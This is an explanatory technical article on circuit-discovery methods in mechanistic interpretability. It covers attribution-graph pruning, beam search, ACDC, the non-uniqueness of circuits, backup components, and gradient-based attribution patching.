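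The library's own defaults are still 0.8 and 0.98. Its change log, Decode Research's *Releases*, lists no change to them up to version 0.5.0 of April 2026. The limit on the number of features, which applies before pruning, does differ between versions of the documentation. An earlier README for *circuit tracer* includes all features by default, whereas the README for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer*, published from a copy of the project, sets a maximum of 7,500. With 235 active features per token, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary, a prompt would reach this maximum after about 32 tokens. For longer prompts, even the unpruned graph would be missing some active features.

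Two other changes affect what the ranking selects. A release in January 2026 fixed a bug that had inflated the error nodes in some graphs of Llama and Gemma models. Because the shares of each node's input must add up to 1, inflated errors would have lowered the shares of the features. Since February 2026, users can also trace back from any token or from the difference between two tokens, while earlier versions traced back only from the most likely tokens. Tracing from a difference gives less weight to features that raise both tokens equally, so it can change how the features rank.

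Analysts can also choose how much of the selection to do by pruning and how much by training a sparser dictionary. A joint review by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared the options. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with different numbers of active features on GPT-2 and pruned the resulting graphs to different degrees. For a given final size, graphs explained the most when training and pruning both limited the number of features. Heavy pruning of a dense graph gave worse results, as did no pruning. The review recommends training a dictionary with about five to ten times as many active features as the analyst wants in the final graph.

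### Edges that survive every setting

To measure how consistently edges survive different pruning thresholds, Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, computed one attribution graph per prompt and pruned it under several combinations of node and edge thresholds. Each edge received a stability score, the fraction of settings in which it survives. Edges that survive every setting form the core. Those that survive at least half, but not all, are "contingent", and the method marks the rest as noise for the analyst to reject. The experiments used 50 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B, all short factual completions such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia.

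In one analysis, 2.5% of the edges that survived at least one pruning setting survived every setting, and 73% survived fewer than half. The contingent edges in between, about 6,200, carried 45% of the influence. The paper also reports that the core edges, which survived every setting, carried 78%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. The 45% is best read as a sign that the contingent edges matter, rather than as a precise amount.

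That analysis had only three settings, so "fewer than half" means one of three. The settings appear to have been nested, with each looser setting keeping everything the stricter ones kept. If so, the 625 edges that survived all three are the ones kept by the strictest setting, which had thresholds of 0.6 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. The default thresholds would keep about 6,800 edges, and the loosest setting (0.9 and 0.99) about 25,000. An analyst's choice of setting would therefore change the size of the circuit by a factor of up to about 40.

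Parekh points out the problem with nested settings and avoids it in the main experiments by combining a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, and vice versa. Across nine such settings, pairs of circuits shared on average only about a third of their combined edges, but the core still retained about 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. On these prompts, most of the weight is therefore on edges that do not depend on the analyst's choice of thresholds. A researcher who reports only those edges is less likely to base an explanation on an accident of the settings.

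But these edges are still selected for large influence. Every setting uses the same ranking by influence, and changing the threshold only changes how many edges are kept, so the lowest-ranked edges are always removed first. In a run with 25 settings, the edges that survived all of them had on average about 70 times as much influence as those that survived only one. If mechanism B from the earlier example were in such a graph, most settings would remove its 150 small parts, and the method would mark them as noise. A stability test would have to vary the ranking itself to show that a mechanism like this is missing.

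Parekh also tested the core by replacing its nodes' activity with their activity on a prompt with a different answer, then measuring how far the output moved towards that answer. The shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for an equal number of random nodes. Patching all nodes that survived at least one setting produced a shift of 34.2, so 43% of that shift depended on nodes outside the core. An edge's stability correlated only weakly with the effect of ablating it (rank correlation 0.29).

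Both models are small, and one-line factual questions may have unusually concentrated mechanisms. Parekh leaves open whether the results hold for larger models or for behaviour that takes more reasoning.

### Why attention goes where it goes

Changing the pruning threshold cannot add information that was missing from the graph before pruning. The largest such gap in the original method is that the graph doesn't explain why attention goes where it does, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

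One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The model presumably found that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt", but the graph does not show this. Older methods could explain this well-known mechanism, called induction, in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues describe their result as a kind of regression. In the multiple-choice question about World War II, they found three features that appear to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial part, but the graph for the answer "B" did not include their role.

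Leaving out attention can also distort the ranking. A feature that only affects where attention goes has no path to the output in the graph, so its influence is zero and pruning removes it. This omission may explain why "National" had minimal influence in the graph for a model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly acts on the attention patterns, but a reader of the graph would conclude that it hardly matters.

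An edge can also look like a single step when it is the sum of many small contributions, because it adds up the effects of all the attention heads it passes through. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version retrained to use as little attention as possible. In one comparison, the relevant effect involved more than 40 heads in the ordinary model and five in the retrained one. Over ten pruned graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to reach 90% of the attribution.

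### A partial repair

In July 2025, four months after the original method, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention. An attention head gives every pair of positions a score, and the scores decide how much the later position takes from the earlier one. Before the head turns the scores into an attention pattern, each score is a product of the activity at the two positions. If that activity is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

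score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · aⱼ · (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the later position, aⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the earlier position, and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge.

This partly explained the two examples above. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input made the model stop copying "Sally" and produce typical names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the "correct answer" features.

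In another case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features involved in judging the statement receive strong input from rather similar features on the word "banana". The original graphs, which left out attention heads, would therefore have shown much the same edges for both answers. The difference was in the heads that carried the information. One set of heads responds when two properties fit together and another when they clash. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one, only in the input to these heads, was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

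The update has its own selection effects. With 200 active features at each of two positions, a single head has 40,000 pairs of features, and Kamath and colleagues list them by size. Attention to one position also depends on the scores of the others, so a head may attend to one word because something lowered the score of another. The data include these negative terms, but the researchers have no automatic way to find the important ones. They also could not fully explain where the "correct answer" features come from, because error nodes blocked the trace. To calculate what each head does, they replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so the effects passing through the MLPs are no longer linear.

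*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, replacing a model's attention layers with a larger set of simpler units, only a few of which are active at a time. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can now include these units as nodes in graphs of Qwen3-1.7B and list the pairs of features that direct them. Ordinary users can therefore inspect attention, though only in a small model and through another sparse replacement that has to leave something out.

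### Features that matter because they are off

Features that were inactive on the prompt are also missing from the graph before pruning begins. Leaving them out is a sensible way to handle a dictionary of 30 million features, but it assumes that only active features explain what a model does.

The "can't answer" features that Claude 3.5 Haiku switches off for familiar names are a clear exception. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. The method worked well, but it requires the researcher to know what to compare. A researcher would look for a similar prompt on which the model refuses only if they already suspected that it was suppressing a refusal. The main attraction of attribution graphs is that they are supposed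 to work without such a hypothesis.

A researcher who already has a particular inactive feature in mind can add it to the graph by hand. For other cases, Ameisen and colleagues suggest, as future work, ablating active features one at a time to see which inactive features become active. This would find features suppressed by a single active feature, but probably not those suppressed by several at once.

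The same problem affects the outputs. By default, *circuit-tracer* traces back from the most probable tokens, stopping at ten or when they cover 95% of the probability, whichever comes first. If a feature mainly keeps the model from saying a certain word, that word may have too low a probability to be a starting point, and the feature's measured influence then leaves out the suppression. Researchers can choose any token as a starting point, but this helps only if they think of the missing word.

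Moving from single prompts to the whole model does not solve this either. Virtual weights that do not depend on attention are the same on every prompt, so in principle one could read the suppressing connections directly. In practice, many large virtual weights connect features that are never active together and seem to have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by scaling each weight by how strongly the two features occur together:

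adjusted weight = virtual weight × E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target, and E is the average over a large body of text. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their product is zero on every token. The adjusted weight is then zero as well. A feature that suppresses its target only some of the time can still appear in the results, while one that suppresses it every time disappears.

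## Greedy and beam search for circuits

The pruning rules described so far start from a complete graph and delete parts of it. Many tools never build the complete graph, because that would take too much time or memory. They start at the output, follow the connections that look most promising and ignore the others. Unlike a pruned node, a node that the search never reached has no score to look up.

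Beam search is a common method of this kind. At each step, it extends its current paths in every possible way, keeps the N best and permanently discards the rest, where N is the beam width. Greedy search is beam search with N = 1, so it keeps only the best option at each step.

### The transcoder path algorithm

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a beam search to find out what activates a chosen feature on a given prompt. It works as follows:

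1. Start with a path that contains only the target feature.
2. For each current path, calculate how much every earlier feature, attention head and input token contributes to the target through that path. As in attribution graphs, the attention patterns are fixed.
3. Extend each path with its N largest contributors.
4. Pool all the extended paths, keep the N with the largest contributions and save them.
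5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The algorithm then merges the saved paths into a graph and scores each node by summing its contributions over the saved paths that start there. These sums exclude paths that the beam dropped. Dunefsky and colleagues note that error nodes can account for the missing contributions, but such a node would combine what the dictionary failed to reproduce with what the search left out. The published pseudocode also ranks contributions by their signed value, so features that suppress the target rank last.

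The researchers tested the method by guessing, without reading the text, what features in GPT-2 respond to. For one feature, the strongest paths led back to semicolons. On a second prompt, they filtered out paths through a semicolon feature they already knew, and the top features were then those for an opening bracket and a year. They correctly concluded that the target fires on semicolons in academic citations. Many of the citations also had a comma before the year, but the search had not found a comma feature. In a direct test, the target's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it, so the omission was harmless. However, the researchers could run this test only because they had noticed the commas in the text.

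### A feature that the search never reaches

Suppose a target feature receives 0.30 of its activation from feature a, 0.25 from feature b, and 0.05 from each of nine features, c1 to c9. One earlier feature, z, drives all nine c features. Features a, b and z each respond to a different word in the prompt.

With N = 2, the first step keeps the paths from a and b. The second step extends only those two paths, so the search finds the words behind a and b but never reaches z. Yet z accounts for 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 of the target's activation, more than either a or b.

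A wider beam helps, but only gradually:

| Width N | Paths kept after the first step | Score of z in the merged graph |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a and b | not found |
| 3 | a, b and one c | 0.05 |
| 7 | a, b and five c | 0.25 |
| 9 | a, b and seven c | 0.35 |
| 11 | a, b and all nine c | 0.45 |

At N = 3, the search finds z but gives it a ninth of its true score. It ranks z first only when N is at least 9. The necessary width also depends on the scores of competing features. If a received its 0.30 from three earlier features at 0.10 each, those three would push z out of a beam of width 3 at the second step.

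Extra layers make the problem worse because they multiply the number of paths. If each c feature acted on the target through the same nine features in an added layer, only 18 features would lie between z and the target, but they would form 81 paths, each contributing less than 0.006.

Attribution graphs, which replaced this algorithm in 2025, avoid the problem by adding up influence over all paths before pruning. In the example, z then ranks first with 0.45, followed by a with 0.30, b with 0.25 and each c with 0.05.

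Pruning can still cut z off from the target. The scores of the 12 features add up to 1.45. A node threshold of 0.8 keeps z, a, b and four of the c features, so z keeps less than half of its connection to the target. A threshold of 0.7 keeps only one c feature. A threshold of 0.6 keeps none, so z has no route to the target even though it has the highest score in the graph, and its influence is zero when the algorithm recalculates the scores to prune the edges. Treating the nine c features as one supernode worth 0.45 would prevent this, but researchers usually form supernodes only after pruning.

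### Expanding the most influential nodes first

Adding up all paths requires the incoming edges of every node, and computing them takes a separate backward pass for each node. On long prompts, the table of edges also becomes too large to handle, so *circuit-tracer* lets users limit the number of features.

For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes use an adaptive search that expands the nodes with the highest estimated influence first. In each round, the algorithm updates its estimates from the edges it has computed so far, treating unexpanded nodes as error nodes.

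In the example, the algorithm first expands the target and finds all 11 inputs. It then expands a and b, followed by one of the c features, which reveals z with an estimated influence of 0.05. Expanding a second c feature raises the estimate for z to 0.10, which ranks it above the seven c features still in the queue. This improves on beam search because contributions through different paths add up during the search, and weak nodes stay in the queue instead of being dropped immediately.

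A limit of three expansions would still end the search before it found z, but the graph would show that unexpanded nodes supplied 0.45 of the target's input. A researcher could tell from this figure that the search stopped too early, but not what it missed.

### Removing connections one at a time

Other methods start with the whole network and remove whatever seems unnecessary. The best known is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It looks for a circuit that performs a task over a set of prompts, rather than explaining a single prompt. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, not features.

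ACDC visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries to remove the incoming connections one by one, replacing the value that a connection carries with its value on a contrasting prompt. It then measures D, the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. It removes a connection e for good if

D(H without e) − D(H) < τ

where H is the network as it stands at that moment and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Otherwise the connection stays. The algorithm stops once it has tried every connection into every node, and it never reconsiders a decision.

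ACDC can work very well. When applied to how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, it kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and researchers had already identified all 68 by hand.

The order in which ACDC visits connections matters because H already lacks those that ACDC removed earlier. If either of two connections is enough for the task, ACDC removes the first one it tries, which makes the second one necessary.

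Order can also matter when no part is a back-up for another. In the earlier example, mechanism A has 17 parts worth 0.05 each, and mechanism B has 150 parts worth 0.001 each. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the output, so we assume here that it equals the square of the missing share. Removing the first part of B then adds 0.000001 to the divergence, and removing the k-th adds (2k − 1) times as much. With τ = 0.0001, ACDC keeps all of A but removes the first 50 parts of B that it tries, so which 100 parts of B remain depends only on the order in which it tries them.

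This is still better than the three pruning rules from the earlier example, which all removed B entirely. ACDC measures the loss again after every removal, so a diffuse mechanism becomes harder to remove as it shrinks. But this protection depends on the threshold, and with τ = 0.001 ACDC removes all 150 parts. The threshold also applies to each removal separately, so it does not limit the total loss. Even at the stricter setting, the final divergence is 0.0025, or 25 times τ.

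Conmy and colleagues visited later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. They reported one case in which the order changed the results. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name, "Ann". They changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, of which 174 appeared in every circuit. Another 434 appeared in only some circuits. About half of the connections in a typical circuit therefore depended on an arbitrary ordering of heads.

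### What greedy removal guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a single pass of greedy removal is only guaranteed to reach, at some point during the pass, a circuit with at least one necessary part. Repeating passes until no single part can be removed produces a circuit in which every part is individually necessary. This can require a number of tests proportional to the square of the network's size, or on the order of a billion for 32,000 connections.

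Even then, the circuit may be much larger than necessary, as a small example from the paper shows. The example network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. It outputs 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1.

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x₂ |
| v2 and v3 | x₁ |
| v4 and v5 | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v6 | always 0 |

The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do v4 and v5, so the network outputs x₂. Node v1 could produce this output alone. But greedy removal can delete only v6, because removing any other single node changes the output. It therefore ends with five nodes, however many passes it makes. To shrink the circuit further, it would have to remove two nodes at once.

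The example also has more than one correct circuit. Nodes v2 and v4 together output x₂ as well, and neither can do so without the other. This circuit shares no nodes with the circuit consisting of v1.

### Many circuits for the same task

Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 when they searched for an indirect object identification circuit 20 times, each time from a different random starting point. Their main method learns which connections to keep and sets the others to zero. It favours small circuits that can do the task alone and whose removal stops the rest of the model from doing it.

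The circuits had 987 connections on average, about 3% of the total, and ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.95% of cases. Only 20 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, while 6,560 appeared in at least one. When the researchers added a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits, the number that appeared in every circuit fell to 11 and the number that appeared in at least one rose to 7,382, but accuracy was still 99.6%. On each of eight other tasks, most of them about grammar, between 17 and 50 connections appeared in every circuit found without the penalty.

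Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the contributions of different connections roughly add up, and that they can be combined in so many ways that very different sets produce almost the same output. For example, any 16 of mechanism A's 17 parts contribute 0.80. They conclude that a circuit is "one valid realisation among many" rather than the unique mechanism for a task.

However, the searches were far from arbitrary. Twenty random sets of 987 connections would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, and together they would cover about 15,000 connections, more than twice as many as the searches did. The circuits also have more in common than their small number of shared connections suggests. When the researchers ran only connections common to many circuits, 11 were enough for over 90% accuracy.

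Chen and colleagues argue that this core is not the real circuit. They reduced it to three connections, which lead from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. These alone reached 86.7% accuracy, but removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect. Removing all three from circuits the researchers had already found lowered average accuracy to 52%, close to guessing. When they barred the search from using the three, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. These last two results seem to be strong evidence that the core is essential, but after splitting the task into two sentence patterns with the names in a different order, the researchers found small, accurate circuits for each pattern that used none of the three connections.

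Some of the variety probably arises because the test is lenient. A circuit only has to rank one name above another, whatever else it predicts. Chen and colleagues used a different search method to compare this target with a stricter one, which requires a circuit to match the model's predictions for all possible next words. The two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections under the lenient target and 34% under the stricter one.

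The model also may not normally use all of these circuits. Conmy and colleagues tested several search methods on control networks without the trained mechanism. One of these methods, like the main method of Chen and colleagues, learns which parts to keep and sets the rest to zero. It could still improve its score on the control networks, which Conmy and colleagues took as a sign that such methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

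Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are all active during normal operation and are not just back-ups, but one of their own results complicates this. In a separate comparison, they found two circuits that each did the task perfectly and shared only 96 connections. Removing the first circuit from the model left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, so the second circuit did not keep working inside the model without the first. Either both circuits depend on the 96 shared connections, or the rest of the network interferes.

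"The circuit" for a task is therefore best understood as a set of parts that is sufficient under a particular test, kind of ablation and search. It is still useful because it shows one way the model's parts can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the other parts are irrelevant. A typical circuit from the 20 searches left out more than 5,500 connections that were in at least one of the other circuits.

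### What a wider search can and cannot fix

The main defence of greedy and beam search is that exhaustive search is impossible. A network with 32,000 connections has 2^32,000 possible subsets, a number with more than 9,600 digits, while ACDC needs at most one test per connection. Even so, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* reports that ACDC ran out of memory on models with more than 1.4 billion parameters. The paper's alternative groups nodes into clusters, then looks for the circuit inside the most promising ones. This makes larger models manageable, but an early mistake can exclude a whole cluster.

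Researchers can rarely measure how much a beam search misses, because they don't know the best answer. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) did so for a related problem in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*. They used short logical formulas, such as "(cat or car) and white", to describe what neurons in image models respond to, and scored each formula by how well it matched the places where the neuron fired. Trying every formula would have taken around 400 million hours on their larger sets of concepts, so they calculated an upper limit on the score each branch of the search could reach and discarded only branches that could not contain the best formula.

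On the most complex set of concepts, a beam of width 5 missed the best formula for 9% of the neurons in one model, and for 23% and 39% in two others. The scores were usually close. In the first model, where the beam's formula differed from the best one, the beam's formulas averaged 0.073 and the best ones 0.077. But formulas with similar scores can differ in meaning. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table or sink) and white", while the best formula was "(white and table) or sink". Only the second includes sinks of any colour. Circuit search may have a different error rate, but it can also return a wrong explanation that scores nearly as well as the best one.

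Widening the beam is an easy way to check for mistakes of this kind. If doubling N changes the graph substantially, the first search was too narrow. An unchanged graph is weaker evidence that the first search was wide enough. Suppose z acted on the target through 900 features contributing 0.0005 each instead of nine contributing 0.05 each. A beam of width 11 would then give z a score of 0.0045, although its true influence would still be 0.45. For such a mechanism, adding up all paths before selecting works much better than widening the beam.

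Widening the beam cannot recover what the graph leaves out from the start, such as inactive features or the reasons for an attention pattern. It also does not show whether other circuits could do the same task. Repeating the search with a different order or starting point, or with a penalty on reusing the same connections, is more informative about that. A wider search also returns more nodes, so the researcher has to prune more of them to get a readable graph, and may remove the c features at that stage instead.

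## Parts that score near zero because others back them up or cancel them

In the beam search example, each c feature scored low because it contributed little. A part can also score near zero when the model depends on it, and a reasonable pruning rule then removes it because the score is wrong. Usually either another part takes over its role during the test, or the method that estimates its effect fails.

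### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort a circuit's connections by how they combine at the component that receives them. In an AND gate, the receiver works only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

They built a small example of each gate from two attention heads whose outputs add up to x. In the OR gate, each head supplies 1, and the output is

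output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

With both heads on, x is 2 and the output is 1. If a researcher ablates either head, x falls to 1, but the output is still 1. If the researcher ablates both, the output falls to 0. Each head therefore gets a score of zero, although together they account for the whole output.

The AND gate outputs max(0, x − 1). The ADDER gate outputs x, and one of its heads supplies 1.5 instead of 1.

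The scores also depend on which run the test starts from. Noising starts from a normal run and overwrites one part at a time, either with its value from a contrasting prompt or, as here, with zero. Denoising starts from a run in which every part has the contrasting value and restores one part at a time.

| Gate | Output with both heads on | One on | Both off | Noising scores | Denoising scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
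| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 1.5 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Noising tests whether a part is necessary when all the others are present. It finds complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, because each input to an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary. Denoising tests whether a part is sufficient when the others are absent. It finds complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates, because each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient.

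Most circuit-discovery methods use noising, which handles back-ups worst. Noising can also give too much credit. In the AND gate, the two scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that a component's patching score includes interaction effects that depend on the state of other components. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, components with these interactions either disappeared from the results or had inflated scores.

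### Why gradients miss the whole OR gate

Some noising methods find only one head of an OR gate, in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC keeps whichever head it tests last. Methods that learn which connections to keep also end up with one head, because one is needed to reproduce the output and a second would enlarge the circuit for no benefit.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, misses both heads in the OR gate. A gradient is the slope of the output at the model's current state. The gate's output is flat from x = 1 upwards, so at x = 2 the slope is zero for both heads. EAP scores each head while the other is still on, and pruning then removes both. The remaining circuit outputs 0, which makes it unfaithful as well as incomplete. In the denoising direction, EAP takes the slope at x = 0, where it is 1, and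 finds both heads.

### Gates in GPT-2

Chen, Yang and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small using ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep. They used three tasks: indirect object identification, completing the end date of a war that began in 1517, and following "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They ran each method with noising and with denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did.

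The effects of ablation mostly matched the labels. Removing two AND connections into the same component had about the same effect on the model's predictions as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

Circuits found in both directions were also more complete. Removing one from the model reduced performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP.

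The researchers also repeated each search with 30 random seeds. For 1,000-connection circuits on indirect object identification, two EdgePruning circuits differed in about 90 more connections on average with noising alone than with both directions. The figure was 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. EAP's consistency is not evidence of quality, because a consistent method may omit the same parts every time. EAP misses OR gates completely, so it never has to choose arbitrarily between back-ups.

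The share of each gate type depended on the method. ACDC's circuits had about equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also found few AND connections. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute this to both methods favouring connections with large individual effects, which are mostly in ADDER gates. The labelling may also affect the shares, because they kept the noising and denoising circuits at about the same size. When two sets are equally large, the number of items found only in one must equal the number found only in the other. This tends to make the AND and OR counts similar, so the shares are weak evidence about GPT-2.

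In the circuit for indirect object identification, OR gates almost always combined heads that do the same job, as one would expect of back-ups, while AND gates mostly combined heads that do different jobs.

### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first noticed backup components while working out the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) then reported that when researchers ablate a component during factual recall, others compensate. The paper calls this surprising, because models don't undergo ablation in normal use and the spare capacity looks like a waste of parameters. It also warns that ranking components by the total effect of ablating them distorts the picture of the intact network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour for individual attention heads on ordinary pretraining text, in many later layers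 of several models, though the repair was noisy and incomplete.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much back-up heads can distort a score. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads help produce the right name in indirect object identification. The right name's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) was 2.57 above the wrong name's. Removing all three heads reduced this lead only to 2.29, so they would appear to account for about 11% of it in an ablation test. But eight back-up heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held these eight at their normal output, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

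Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the intact model, a fully dormant back-up and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero, so no score based only on these can separate them. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known back-up above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

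This works only if the researcher already knows which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the output about as much, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The evidence from other mechanisms is also weaker. The ranking agreed somewhat with how much repair each head did in 11 of 12 further cases, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

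"Dormant" may also be the wrong word for many back-ups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the main signal before anyone removed it. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 (the intact model) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). For 68 of 81 later neurons and directions, the contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

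contribution = own + γ · λ

Fifty-two of the 68 had a negative γ, which makes them counterweights. As the main signal weakens, they oppose the right answer less, and many eventually support it. In an ablation test, this looks like a back-up switching on.

By the same formula, a part can seem inert because two effects cancel. If "own" is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the part contributes 0 in the intact model but 0.5 once the main signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, at one position in the text, and chose neurons and directions whose output had a readable connection to truth or falsity, so their explanation may not cover all self-repair.

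Some circuits have no strong back-up. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed a circuit from each of four models and searched again with the same gradient-based method, they found almost nothing. The paper notes that a back-up could still be spread over many connections. The method could also miss several back-ups that compensate for each other, because each would again score close to zero.

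### Attribution patching and saturation

On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a model the size of Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a gradient-based estimate that takes two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (contrasting value − normal value) · (gradient of the output measure at the normal value)

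This is a first-order approximation. It assumes the output keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the contrasting value, so it fails when the curve is flat at the normal value and steep further on.

Attention often works like this. Each attention score compares a query at the later position with a key at the earlier one, and the softmax function turns a head's scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is

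w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s measures the advantage of its score over all the others. Suppose s is 8 on the normal prompt and −2 on the contrasting one. The weight is 0.9997 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so patching the key would lower it by 0.88. But at s = 8 the slope is only w(1 − w), or about 0.000335. Multiplied by the change of 10 in s, this gives an estimated fall of 0.0034, about 260 times too small. The more firmly a head attends to one word, the flatter the curve, so the keys and queries behind the most decisive attention can get the lowest scores.

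Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the softmax exactly with the patched key or query, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives the correct fall of 0.88. Doing this for every key and query takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

An exact softmax doesn't help when two words carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher ablates either of the first two scores, the softmax moves all the weight to the other and the output is still 1. Only ablating both changes the output, so the head contains an OR gate. Edin and colleagues found such gates in every input they tested, averaging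 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset, although these counts also depend on the cut-offs they chose.

### Effects that cancel

A part can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose that patching a neuron changes the output by +1.00 directly and −0.90 indirectly, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

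To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues introduced GradDrop. It repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the absolute values:

combined estimate = (|estimate without layer 1| + … + |estimate without layer L|) / (L − 1)

Suppose the model has ten layers, and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The combined estimate is 1.08 / 9 = 0.12, so the neuron's score is no longer close to zero. This takes one backward pass per layer.

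Together, the two fixes form a method called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test on the largest model, they compared each part's estimated rank with its true rank on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain. For attention, most of the improvement came from recalculating the softmax. For neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that the original method had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so cancellation is a good explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

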